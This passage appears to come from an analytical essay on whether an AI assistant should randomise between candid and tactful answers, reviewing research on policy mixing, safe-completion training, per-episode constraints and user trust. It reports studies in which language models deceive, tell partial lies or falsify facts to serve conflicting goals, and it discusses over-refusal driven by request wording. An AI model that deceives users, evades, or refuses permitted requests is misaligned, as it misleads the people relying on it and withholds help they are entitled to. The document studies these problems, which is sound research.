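Another objection is that somebody has to set the floor, and an operator might set it too low for candour if pleasant answers keep customers subscribed. London accepts that setting limits on risk takes judgement, but wants a public justification showing that researchers treat each participant as an equal. His test also relies on the opinion of relevant experts, not the researcher's own. An operator could similarly ask experienced advisers whether at least a reasonable minority of them would give this answer to this founder. The advisers could all share a blind spot, but they would have less reason than the operator to prefer answers that keep customers subscribed.

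A single floor for every value may also be too crude, since an answer worth (9, 3.9) fails a floor of 4 while one worth (4, 4) passes. London's approach is more flexible because it gives special protection to *basic interests*, the abilities and freedoms that people need to form and pursue a plan of life. Under it, researchers may ask volunteers to accept a placebo for baldness or mild allergies even though effective treatments exist, because going without treatment doesn't threaten those interests.

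If a founder is about to mortgage her house, financial ruin could threaten her basic interests, but a blunt answer probably wouldn't. The operator could then raise the floor for candour to 7 and lower the floor for tact to 2. Only the candid and direct answers would pass, so she would hear that her forecast was too optimistic whichever one the assistant drew.

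## Whether a single response can do as well as the mixture

Under the floor of 4, the assistant could still randomise only because writers had found two more answers to the business-plan request. Writers might also find a single answer that makes randomising pointless. An answer that scored (7, 7) would beat the coin toss's average of (6, 6) on both values, and the assistant could give it to every founder.

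### The straight-line test

A single answer can beat a mixture without being evenly balanced between candour and tact. Randomising between the candid answer, (10, 2), and the evasive one, (2, 10), gives average scores that add up to 12, whatever the odds. A single answer whose scores add up to more than 12 therefore has more tact than the mixture with the same candour. For example, an answer worth (9, 4) beats being candid in seven conversations out of eight, which averages (9, 3). The scores of the direct and gentle answers, (7, 4) and (4, 7), add up to 11, so each has slightly less tact than the mixture with the same candour.

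The result also depends on how the operator measures each value. Suppose it measures candour by the share of founders who come away knowing that the forecast is unrealistic, rather than by a score out of 10. If that share is 95% after the candid answer, 5% after the evasive one and 60% after the guarded one, then 50% of founders would know after a coin toss between the first two, fewer than after the guarded answer. A developer who claims that no compromise does as well as the mixture should therefore be able to explain what a point of candour stands for.

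### When one answer can serve both values

Candour and tact are fairly easy to combine, because candour depends mostly on an answer's content and tact mostly on its wording. An assistant could write that the business runs out of money within a year if a normal share of customers renew, that first forecasts often have this problem, and that the market research is good enough to support a better forecast. That answer includes all the bad news. No wording will make a founder glad to hear it, but there is no obvious reason for the answer to score only 5 for tact.

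It is harder to find a compromise when the choice is whether to reveal a fact. Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant whether her team is about to close. It is, and management has told the assistant to keep this confidential. Telling her would be candid but would break the confidence, while denying it would keep the confidence at the expense of candour. A hint such as "it might be wise to keep your options open" gives away much of the secret without telling her anything she can rely on, so it could easily serve both values worse than a coin toss between telling and denying would on average. But the coin toss is also a poor solution, because if ten members of the team ask and the assistant tosses a coin each time, the chance that it tells none of them is less than one in a thousand.

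Whether a single response can do as well as the mixture depends largely on what counts as candour. If the assistant says that it can't discuss staffing plans and names a manager who can, it hasn't deceived the employee, though it hasn't informed her either. If candour only requires not misleading her, this answer fully serves both candour and confidentiality. It works only if the assistant says the same thing when no closure is planned, since otherwise the refusal would reveal that one is.

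A choice that looks like yes or no can also have a third option when the assistant has something else to offer. In *AI-LieDar*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had language models play agents whose goals conflicted with telling the truth. One agent had to persuade tenants to renew their leases in a building with noisy renovation work. An agent running on GPT-4o told a noise-sensitive tenant about the work, offered a discount and flexible terms, and got the renewal. It succeeded by changing the deal, which an assistant without the authority to offer discounts couldn't have done.

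The quality of a compromise also depends on how well the model writes. A model that can soften a warning only by making it vaguer will produce compromises like (5, 5), while a better model might reach (7, 7) for the same request. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, point out that nobody knows the true Pareto front in real applications, so researchers have to define it relative to a training procedure. If a developer finds that every compromise falls below the line, that result applies only to its current model, and it should check again when it has a better one.

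### Three kinds of mixing

In research on language models, "mixing" refers to three different operations. Suppose a developer has trained one model for candour and another for tact. The developer can pick one at random at the start of each conversation, which is a mixture policy. It can multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each response and rescale the results so they add up to 1. This is called a *log-linear combination* because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Or it can average the models' *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, to make a single new model.

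Suppose the candid model gives the candid, evasive and guarded answers with probabilities (0.65, 0.05, 0.30), and the tactful model gives them with probabilities (0.05, 0.65, 0.30). Drawing one model per conversation leaves guarded answers at 30%, with 35% for each of the others. An equal log-linear combination takes the square root of the product for each answer and rescales, so the probability of a guarded answer is

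$$\frac{\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.30}}{\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.05} + \sqrt{0.05 \times 0.65} + \sqrt{0.30 \times 0.30}} \approx \frac{0.30}{0.66} \approx 0.45.$$

Candid and evasive answers fall to about 27% each. The log-linear combination shifts probability towards answers that both models produce fairly often, and whether this helps depends on the straight-line test. With the guarded answer at (5, 5), drawing a model at random averages 5.7 on each value, and the combination averages about 5.5. If the guarded answer were worth (7, 7) instead, drawing a model would average 6.3 and the combination about 6.5.

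Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) prove in *MPO* that a log-linear combination of specialist models maximises a weighted sum of the values minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, provided that each specialist maximises its own value minus the same penalty. The combination may therefore give up some of the average score to stay closer to the original model.

Multiplying probabilities also can't create an answer that neither model gives. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) shows this with three possible outputs worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). A coin toss between the first two averages (0.5, 0.5), so the third is better on both values. But a model trained only on the first value always gives the first output, and a model trained only on the second always gives the second. Both give the third output a probability of zero, so the product is zero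 too. Averaging the models' parameters also failed to find the third output, while a single model trained on many different weightings of the two values learned it. The paper also proves that a log-linear combination of nearly optimal single-value models is close to the best possible when each model gives a reasonable probability to the other's outputs.

Averaging parameters has no formula as simple as the other two. The developer can't work out what the averaged model would do from the probabilities in the example, because its behaviour depends on how each model's parameters produce those probabilities. The developer has to build the averaged model and test it.

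None of these operations guarantees that every user gets a compromise. In the example, the log-linear combination still gives more than half of founders either the candid or the evasive answer, and which one they get is random.

### Measured trade-offs in language models

Rame and colleagues in effect applied the straight-line test to parameter averaging. They hypothesised that, on each value, the averaged model scores at least as high as the matching weighted average of the specialists' scores, which is also the average score a developer would get by drawing a specialist at random with those weights as probabilities. They trained specialists from LLaMA-7b, a small model from 2023, to summarise news and Reddit posts, answer technical questions, write film reviews and act as an assistant. They used two automatic graders for each task and report that the averaged models' results lay above the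 straight line between the specialists.

This is weaker evidence about candour and tact than it seems. For summaries, one grader measured completeness and the other factual accuracy, which can conflict. For the other tasks, all the graders measured whether the answer was adequate and differed mainly in how their developers built them. It is much easier for one response to score well on two graders when both measure the same quality. The method also requires specialist models that start from the same trained model and stay close to it, because averaging fails for models trained separately from scratch.

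Wang, Kidambi and colleagues later trained one model to summarise text using many weightings of the values, including intermediate ones. It mostly did better on both values than models made by averaging parameters. The summarising task was no easier, but the training method had moved the front outwards.

The figures from Wang, Gui and colleagues allow a direct comparison with a lottery. They trained three specialists from Qwen 2.5-7B, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare each model's responses with the original model's. The lottery rows below are averages of the three specialists' win rates, and are approximate because those rates leave out ties.

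| Penalty for drifting | Method | Helpful (%) | Harmless (%) | Humorous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Even lottery over specialists | 47.9 | 48.8 | 49.4 |
| Strong | Averaged parameters | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 |
| Strong | Log-linear combination | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| Weak | Even lottery over specialists | 47.3 | 53.0 | 47.3 |
| Weak | Averaged parameters | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 |
| Weak | Log-linear combination | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 |

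With the strong penalty, both blends beat the lottery on all three values. With the weak penalty, both do worse than the lottery on helpfulness, and the log-linear combination's lowest win rate, 46.3%, is below the lottery's lowest, 47.3%. Even so, no lottery over the specialists could match the log-linear combination on all three values, because the combination's win rates add up to 153.5 and a lottery's can't add up to more than the highest total for any specialist, 151.5. This 2-point margin is small, given that the result depends on AI judges.

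The values may also conflict less than their names suggest. With the weak penalty, the log-linear combination gave almost no weight to the humorous specialist, because the harmless one already scored well for humour.

A more recent method leaves the main model unchanged and uses small additional models to steer its choice of each token. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIS*, tested it on 100 new prompts per dataset, with three responses to each. With Llama-2 models of two sizes, it reached better trade-offs than averaging parameters or combining probabilities. When helpfulness and harmlessness had equal weight, an AI judge preferred its responses to those of the averaged model 67.5% of the time with the smaller model and 62% with the larger.

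These comparisons are with other blends, so they don't show whether the method would beat a lottery. In most cases the method also did better than standard training when it was set to a single value. A lottery between its own most helpful and most harmless settings would therefore be harder to beat than one between models trained the standard way on a single value.

An operator can also adapt to users without a lottery by keeping several models and letting each user choose the one that suits her. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes how to pick a small set of models so that every weighting of the values has a nearly optimal model in the set. For the business plan, suppose the candid, evasive and (7, 7) answers are available. If the operator keeps only the candid and evasive ones, users lose at most one-seventh of the best possible score, and the loss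 is largest when the two values have equal weight. The number of models needed depends on the number of values and the accuracy required, but not on the number of users.

All of these methods rely on weighted sums, so they tend to miss unsupported compromises like (5, 5), which a lottery would beat. This biases the evidence towards compromises above the line. The results show that good compromises exist for some pairs of values, but they are weaker evidence about pairs where every compromise is poor. Because the results are averages, they also can't be used to tell whether each response was itself a compromise.

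### Partial answers instead of refusals

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved towards training its models to give graded answers to risky requests. Earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The paper gives an example of two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the more technically worded request in full and refused the other. Though not random, its choice depended on wording that made no difference to the danger.

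The newer method, *safe-completion* training, judges the response instead of the request. Automatic graders give each response a score between 0 and 1 for helpfulness, $h$, and another for safety, $s$. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s.$$

A full answer to a dangerous request gets a reward of 0 because its safety score $s$ is 0, and a bare refusal gets a low reward because its helpfulness score $h$ is low. A response that explains the general principles, points to professional standards and leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6.

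The training multiplies each response's scores together before averaging across responses, so it uses ESR and gives a model no reason to mix. If full compliance scores (1, 0) and a bare refusal scores (0, 1), a coin toss between them averages 0.5 on both values but earns a reward of 0 every time.

In the main experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and graded four responses to each. On requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, the safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe responses. On malicious requests, its safe responses scored over 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

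Human reviewers then compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model in 30%; the rest were ties.

Yuan and colleagues didn't test using a coin toss to decide whether to comply or refuse. The model trained to refuse was probably harder to outperform than a coin toss, though, because it gave a full answer or refused based on the request, which should lead to fewer mistakes than choosing by chance.

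One reason for caution is that OpenAI was testing its own method, and its helpfulness scale favours the new style by giving a bare refusal 1 point and concrete alternatives up to 3. The grading can't explain the whole result, though, because human reviewers who worked without OpenAI's safety policy reached similar conclusions. Another reason for caution is that the safe-completion model gave unsafe responses to malicious requests slightly more often, although Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

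Some requests still call for a yes or a no. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, OpenAI's policy is to refuse even general information it would otherwise allow. *ALTSTEER* (2026) also keeps a firm boundary between requests a model answers and those it refuses, and tries to improve the refusals by adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

### When honesty conflicts with another goal

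It is harder to establish whether models mix or compromise when honesty would put them at a disadvantage. Su and colleagues ran 2,160 simulated conversations using six models. In each, an agent had damaging information, such as a fault in a product it was selling, and GPT-4o played the other party, who tried to uncover it. An automatic grader classed the agent as truthful if it disclosed everything relevant, as telling a partial lie if it left something out or was vague about it, and as falsifying if it stated something untrue. The grader matched the majority verdict of three human graders 85% of the time.

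No model was truthful in more than half of its conversations. GPT-4o was truthful in 41%, told partial lies in 53% and falsified in 6%. For Llama 3 70B the figures were 7%, 63% and 30%.

GPT-4o's results look like those of a mixture, but they combine many scenarios. The model might have been truthful every time in 41% of the scenarios, or 41% of the time in every scenario. Rerunning the scenarios would distinguish these cases. In the first case, two runs of the same scenario would always agree on whether the model was truthful, while in the second they would disagree about 48% of the time.

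A partial lie isn't necessarily a compromise either, because the category covers agents that said nothing about the problem, as in the evasive answer to the business plan, as well as agents that were vague about it, as in the guarded answer. Some agents also changed during a conversation. One withheld information and then told the truth when pressed, while another was vague at first and ended up lying.

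Su and colleagues report that models tended to be either completely truthful or completely deceptive when the goal was concrete, such as selling a car, and hedged more when protecting an organisation's public image. This would fit the idea that some facts are hard to half-disclose, but the figures support it better for some models than for others. In the category that includes sales, GPT-4o still told partial lies in 49% of conversations, close to its 53% overall. Llama 3 70B fits better, with partial lies in 39% of these conversations compared with 63% overall, but it told more outright falsehoods instead and was no more truthful than usual.

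In the same category, telling GPT-4o that honesty was the top priority also shifted the balance, making it about 40% more truthful but reducing its success at the assigned goal by up to 15%. The agent that renewed the noise-sensitive tenant's lease avoided this trade-off, but Su and colleagues picked out this single case to show what is possible.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are weak evidence about current assistants. *Trilemma* (2026) sets up a newer test in a simulated company with fictional employees, messages and calendars. The agent may make a false claim, disclose private information or leave its task unfinished. Leaving the task unfinished can be the honest choice, since an agent that openly declines to share a secret neither lies nor reveals it.

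## Whether good interactions make up for bad ones

If no single answer does as well as the mixture, the case for randomising depends on whether candid answers in some conversations make up for evasive answers in others. That depends partly on who gets which answer.

### Who bears the result

A founder who consults the assistant once has a 50% chance of an evasive answer. Like a patient who undergoes a treatment once, she has reason to judge it by the outcome she gets (ESR). *It's a matter of timescale* gives the opposite example of a company that processes many video-editing jobs every day, so it can judge the results by average power use and delay (SER).

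A founder who keeps coming back is an intermediate case. If she has four conversations and the assistant randomises again each time, the chance that she never gets a candid answer is $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%. Suppose that her conversations do offset one another, and that she judges them by the lower of her two average scores.

| Conversations | Chance of no candid answer | Expected utility, mixture | Utility, guarded compromise |
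|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 4.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.02 | 5 |

She needs ten conversations for the mixture to do even slightly better than the compromise. An assistant that remembered her could instead alternate between the two answers, giving her an average of (6, 6) after two conversations. Repeated use is therefore a better argument for alternating than for randomising.

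Her good conversations may not make up for the bad ones at all. If all four are about the same plan, she needs only one candid answer to learn that the forecast is wrong, provided she hears it before she borrows the money. But if she asks about a forecast, a lease, a new employee and a supplier's contract, she won't learn that the forecast is wrong from a candid answer about the lease.

### Over what period results add up

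For one person, the right period to measure over depends on how a harm builds up. *It's a matter of timescale* uses the example of toxic exposure at work, which can injure a worker within a day if the dose is large, or over months if the doses are small. A responsible employer therefore has to watch the daily dose, the monthly total and the long-run average. SER covers only the long-run average, and if each run lasts a month, ESR covers only the monthly total.

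The paper simulates a company that assigns three workers to three tasks every day for 30 days. Less skilled workers absorb more of the toxin, so the most dangerous task gives the least skilled worker a dose of about 56 and the most skilled about 17.5. Under ESR, the program learned to rotate the workers and kept everyone's monthly dose close to a threshold of 400, although it sometimes exceeded the daily limit. Under SER, it protected only the two more skilled workers. A program that combined all three periods put the least skilled worker on the worst task even more often.

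These results come from three training runs with an invented company, and the paper offers them only as an illustration. But they show that the program could sacrifice one worker because its utility function added up the results of all three, so gains for two could outweigh a loss for the other. A longer period can't fix this problem, because a worker's safe days can make up for her own dangerous ones but not for a colleague's.

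### What averages leave out

Suppose founders ask four questions in each conversation. One assistant tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to be candid in all four answers or evasive in all four. Another always gives two candid answers and two evasive ones. Both are candid half the time, so their average scores are the same if each answer counts equally. But half of the founders who use the first assistant get no candid answers, while everyone who uses the second gets two.

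*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) explains why average scores can't distinguish a system that spreads its violations evenly across episodes from one that concentrates them in a few terrible episodes. An average score depends only on how often the system takes each action in each situation, counted over all episodes, and moving a bad action from one episode to another doesn't change that count.

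To see the difference, a tester has to judge each conversation as a whole before averaging, for example by recording whether it contained any candid answer. The average is then the share of conversations with no candid answer.

### The Craftax experiment

Singh and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice using Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and deals with animals and monsters. They created three dilemmas in which behaving badly earns more points. In No Killing, killing a harmless creature such as a cow is a violation, although the agent could grow plants for food instead. In Sustainability, every unit of wood after the first eight in an episode is a violation. In Proportional Force, killing a hostile creature from more than five tiles away is a violation.

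They compared four ways of training an agent:

- A fixed penalty takes 10 points off for each violation. Some versions also end the episode, either at the first violation or at the fourth.
- A weighted sum combines the game score with the penalties, using one of five weights.
- An average limit caps the mean number of violations per episode. Training raises the penalty while the mean is above the cap and lowers it when the mean is below. This is a *Lagrangian* method.
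- A per-episode budget allows a set number of violations in each episode and uses ESR.

For the budget, let $R$ be the game score in an episode, $v$ the number of violations and $k$ the number allowed. The utility is

$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - c\,v,$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that climbs steeply from 0 to 1 and $c$ is a small charge for each violation. With one violation allowed and $c = 1$, an episode that scores 34 points is worth about 32.9 if the agent kills one creature and about −1.9 if it kills two. Good behaviour in other episodes can't restore the lost points.

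The study used 183 training runs, with three random seeds for each setting. Singh and colleagues then tested every agent in the same version of the game, with no penalties or early endings, and counted every violation. Each setting produced about 2,400 complete episodes.

The methods' average results were indistinguishable. In No Killing, an unrestricted agent scored 37.1 points and killed at least one harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Agents that avoided nearly all killing scored 5 or 6 points lower, whichever method was used. Between those extremes, all the methods traded points for violations at about the same rate. Singh and colleagues found differences between the methods when they compared individual episodes from agents with similar average scores.

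| Training method | Average score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The large figure for the weighted sum is hard to compare fairly, because that agent scored about a point higher and committed violations nearly twice as often on average, so one would expect it to have more bad episodes. The average limit is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is much smaller, at roughly 10 episodes in 2,400 against 31.

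The agents trained with a budget could also see their running totals of points and penalties, which might have helped them stop in time. Singh and colleagues therefore gave the same totals to an agent trained with a weighted sum. In its worst tenth of episodes, it averaged 1.12 killings at a score of 32.5, close to the ordinary weighted-sum agent, which averaged 1.18 at a score of 32.9. The extra information alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

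The gap was wider in Sustainability. At scores of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations with the per-episode budget and 3.73 with the average limit. The paper also reports that the two agents exceeded one violation in 10% and 55% of episodes respectively. The 10% is hard to reconcile with 1.14, because if a tenth of episodes had two or more violations, the worst tenth would average at least 2. The 10% may be the share of episodes with at least one violation.

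Sustainability was a weaker test in other ways. The penalty for a permitted violation almost cancelled the points gained from it, so the agent had little reason to use its allowance. One training run collapsed, and a single weighted-sum agent did better on the averages. Proportional Force provided no evidence about the methods, because even an unrestricted agent hardly ever killed from a distance. All the results come from one game, and the margins of error are wide because there were only three seeds.

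### Fewer violations or a more even spread

The paper's tables give different figures for how often the agent with the per-episode budget killed anything in No Killing, 56% of episodes in one and 48% in the other. The agent with the average limit did so in 48% of episodes. If 56% is correct, the agent with the budget killed about 0.56 creatures per episode, compared with 0.49 for the agent with the average limit. The agent with the budget also had more violations per 1,000 steps, at 1.7 compared with 1.6.

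The experiment therefore supports the claim that a per-episode budget spreads violations more evenly, but not the claim that it reduces their number. Singh and colleagues defend per-episode budgets by arguing that good conduct in one episode doesn't restore a creature harmed in another. But the same is true within a single episode. Killing two cows does them the same harm whether it happens in one episode or two, so anyone concerned for the cows should care about the total number killed.

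Spreading bad answers evenly across conversations matters more for an assistant, because all the bad answers in a conversation usually affect the same user. A user who gets one vague answer about a loan can ask a follow-up question, but after four she may go ahead with a bad loan. Limiting the number of bad answers in each conversation protects her from that, though she would still want the assistant to give fewer of them overall.

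### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

Developers who train language models to be both helpful and safe have often set a limit on average harm. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a flaw in this approach, which it calls *safety compensation*. A scoring model gives each response a harm score, and a response is safe if its score is zero or less. In the paper's example, a model's responses to two prompts score −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

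The proposed solution is to count every negative cost as zero. The average in the example then becomes 2.5, which exceeds the limit, and extra caution on one prompt no longer offsets an unsafe response to another. In theory, a model meets the new limit only if all its responses are safe. In practice, training penalises unsafe responses but caps how large the penalty can grow, so some unsafe responses remain.

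Peng and colleagues tested this on two small models. After training with a limit on average cost, Alpaca-7B reached an average of −12.5, well within the limit, but 9.4% of its responses were still unsafe. With their method, 3.9% were unsafe. For Llama 3.2 3B, 23.3% of responses were unsafe under the average limit and 8.5% with their method. On a different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 51% of Alpaca's responses as safe under the average limit and 72% with their method.

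The 9.4% is direct evidence that a model can have a comfortably safe average and still give unsafe responses. It is less clear that removing compensation caused the improvement, because the new method also lowered the average cost. Both models are old and small by current standards, but later studies have found similar problems with averages.

### Limiting the share of failures

Training a model for a new task can weaken its earlier safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, try to prevent this with a *chance constraint*, which limits the share of examples on which the model may get worse. For prompts with known safe responses, they measure how much the log-probability of each response falls. In their main experiments, it may fall by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of examples.

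A limit of 0.1 on the average change would be much looser. Suppose a tenth of the examples worsen by 0.9 and the rest don't change. The average change is 0.09, which is within this limit, but twice the permitted share of examples have passed the threshold.

Entesari and Fazlyab trained three models on three tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, sorting news stories and solving school maths problems. They made half of the training data harmful and repeated the training with three seeds. Before task training, Qwen 3.5 4B gave harmful responses to 35.0% of 700 test prompts. Ordinary training on the first task raised this to 54.6%, while their method kept it at 34.0%. On maths, the harmful response rate was 36.0% with their method and 63.7% with ordinary training, but accuracy was 27% with their method and 63% with ordinary training.

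The constraint limits how much a model deteriorates, so a model that starts out unsafe can stay that way. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to about 79% of the test prompts before task training and to 78–79% afterwards. The main comparison also doesn't include a version of the same method that limits the average instead, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from limiting the share of failures.

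### Limits for each example

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, object that a limit on the share of failures does not limit their size. If 5% of examples may exceed a threshold, those examples may exceed it by any amount. Their method instead sets a limit for every training example and gives each example its own penalty, which increases for as long as the example exceeds its limit.

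Some limits may be impossible to meet together, so an optional version lets training loosen them for a penalty. The penalty rises with the square of the loosening, so training avoids large failures more strongly than small ones. For example, loosening one limit by 4 units adds a penalty of 16, while loosening four limits by 1 unit each adds a total of 4.

Hounie and colleagues compared limits on each example with limits on the average in three tasks. For refusing harmful requests, the worst 5% of test results had an average violation score of 0.09 with individual limits and 0.31 with an average limit. The scores were 9.4 and 18 for deciding when to use a software tool, and 2.4 and 120 for ranking passages of text. Tightening the average limit in the ranking task still left a long tail of large violations.

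The model with individual safety limits refused every harmful prompt in one test set, and its score for following ordinary instructions fell by 5%. A model with an average limit refused as often, but its score fell by 9%. On another set of prompts, only 96% of the first model's responses were harmless. Meeting a limit on every training example doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it on new prompts. The experiments also used only small models.

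These individual limits also do not guarantee that two people with the same request will be treated the same. In the safety task, the limit evens out the chances across prompts by requiring a certain probability that the model refuses each harmful prompt. If the required probability were 95%, the model could still comply one time in twenty, and who got the unsafe response would depend on luck.

### A budget for the rate of harm

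Operators often state their requirements as rates, such as helping with at most 10% of harmful requests and refusing at most 10% of harmless ones. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, builds these two limits into training for a small model that reads both text and images. A penalty for harmful answers rises while their measured rate is above the limit and falls once it is below. A second penalty works the same way for unnecessary refusals.

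The budget works only if the measured rate is accurate. Han's automatic scorer gave a refusal rate of 18% on harmless requests when the true rate was about 2%. Training therefore kept pushing the model to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harm. Han corrected the scorer using a few hundred labelled responses. On 1,037 new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the share of harmful answers, averaged over three seeds, was 4.8% with the corrected budget, 7.6% with the uncorrected one and 8.9% with standard training. The model trained with the corrected budget refused no more than 2% of 400 harmless requests.

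This kind of budget avoids the compensation that Peng and colleagues describe. A safe response counts as roughly zero harm, never less than zero, so it can't cancel a harmful one. But the model can still do better on some prompts and worse on others. Compared with standard training, the corrected budget removed 168 harmful responses across the three seeds and added 40. The rate reflects only the net reduction of 128, although the 40 new harmful responses could involve different users and dangers.

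The evidence is preliminary. Han is the sole author, a language-model research agent wrote and ran the code, and one person labelled 200 responses for the human check. The study also doesn't compare a budget for the rate with limits on individual prompts.

### Harms and costs

Some resources do offset across interactions, because every interaction draws on the same budget and only the total matters. Singh and colleagues give power and bandwidth as examples, and recommend simpler methods based on averages for them. The transport operator described by Roijers and colleagues can save pollution credits in a clean week and use them in a dirty one. An AI company with an average computing budget of 2 cents per conversation can spend 10 cents on a difficult request if enough others cost less.

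Founders don't pool their gains and losses. If one of them loses her house, her loss is just as large even if the assistant saved somebody else's.

Defenders of averages can accept all this and still say that fewer harms are better than more. Suppose one version of an assistant fails to warn 10 founders in 1,000, and another fails to warn 30. The first is better, although its successes don't compensate the 10 people it fails. An operator who refused to compare these numbers couldn't use them to choose between the two versions, and no version of a language model is likely to be free of failures.

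This is a good reason to measure failure rates, but it gives little support for randomising. An operator with a failure rate of 1% is usually trying to reduce it, and would warn the remaining founders if it knew how. Under the half-and-half mixture, the assistant withholds the warning from 500 founders in every 1,000, though it could have warned them all.

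## Whether candour keeps its value when given only sometimes

A candid answer helps a founder only if she can rely on it, and that depends on what the assistant tells everybody else. The 500 founders who get a candid answer may therefore lose something from the mixture, even though the (6, 6) average counts each of their answers at the full 10 for candour.

### What praise means under a mixture

Suppose half of all business plans are good. A candid assistant praises only the good ones, and an evasive assistant praises every plan in the same words. A founder who hears praise from the candid assistant can be certain that her plan is good. If she hears it from the evasive assistant, the chance that her plan is good is still one half.

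Now suppose the assistant is evasive in a share $e$ of its conversations and candid in the rest, and the draw doesn't depend on the plan. Good plans always get praise, and bad plans get it with probability $e$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{praise}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + e/2} = \frac{1}{1+e}.$$

With an even mixture, $e$ is 1/2 and the chance is two-thirds. The chance is the same for every founder who hears praise, including those whose conversation was candid, because the praise is worded the same way in both kinds of conversation, so founders can't tell which kind they had.

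Criticism keeps its full meaning because the evasive assistant never criticises. The loss therefore falls on founders with good plans. The scores in the business-plan example omit this loss because they all concern a flawed plan.

How much value candour loses when it is given only sometimes depends on what is at stake. Suppose launching a good business gains 1 unit, launching a bad one loses 3, and not launching is worth 0. If half of all plans are good, a founder without advice shouldn't launch, because she would lose 1 unit on average. If the assistant is always candid, she launches only when her plan is good and gains 0.5 on average. If it is candid half the time and otherwise praises every plan, a praised plan has a 2/3 chance of being good. Launching after praise is then worth 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = −1/3 on average, so she still shouldn't launch, and the advice is worth nothing to her.

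| Share of evasive conversations | Chance that a praised plan is good | Average gain from the advice | Average gain if evasion is recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One-tenth | 91% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| One-third | 75% | 0 | 0.33 |
| One-half | 67% | 0 | 0.25 |

The last column applies if founders can spot an evasive answer, perhaps because it praises the research and the layout but gives no verdict on the forecast. Praise for the forecast then comes only from candid conversations, so it keeps its full value. A founder who gets no verdict knows it and can ask an accountant. The gain falls in proportion to the number of missing verdicts, as the (6, 6) average requires. But an evasive answer that founders see through may not deserve its 10 for tact.

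The guarded compromise has a different weakness, which is that most founders won't know how to interpret the hint. A founder who knows that the assistant writes "may deserve a second look" only about bad forecasts would learn as much from that phrase as from a blunt verdict.

### Whether people discount the advice

Bayes' rule describes a founder who knows the odds and reasons perfectly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how real people respond to an unreliable assistant. Students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The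 researchers warned every student in the instructions that the advisor might not always be correct.

The researchers gave the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment, with 123 students, but not in another, with 128. The table shows the share of students who switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Assistant's record | With correct answers given | Without them |
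|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

Students who could check the advice learned to discount it. When the half-right assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 77% of the time in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. The rate was higher in the fifth because the researchers had picked a question on which each student was unsure. The evidence that people discount a half-right assistant is weaker than the evidence that they discount one that is never right. The half-right assistant moved students' confidence significantly less than the always-right one did (30 points against 48), but the difference in how many students switched could be due to chance.

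When students didn't have the correct answers, they followed all three assistants equally often, even though they rated the half-right assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

A founder may have to run her business for a year before she finds out whether the assistant was right, so she is more like the students who couldn't check. Candid praise would then still persuade her, but so would evasive praise, and founders who launch bad businesses would be harmed. The comparison isn't exact, because the students were answering quiz questions and the assistant argued against their answers, whereas an evasive assistant tells people what they hope to hear.

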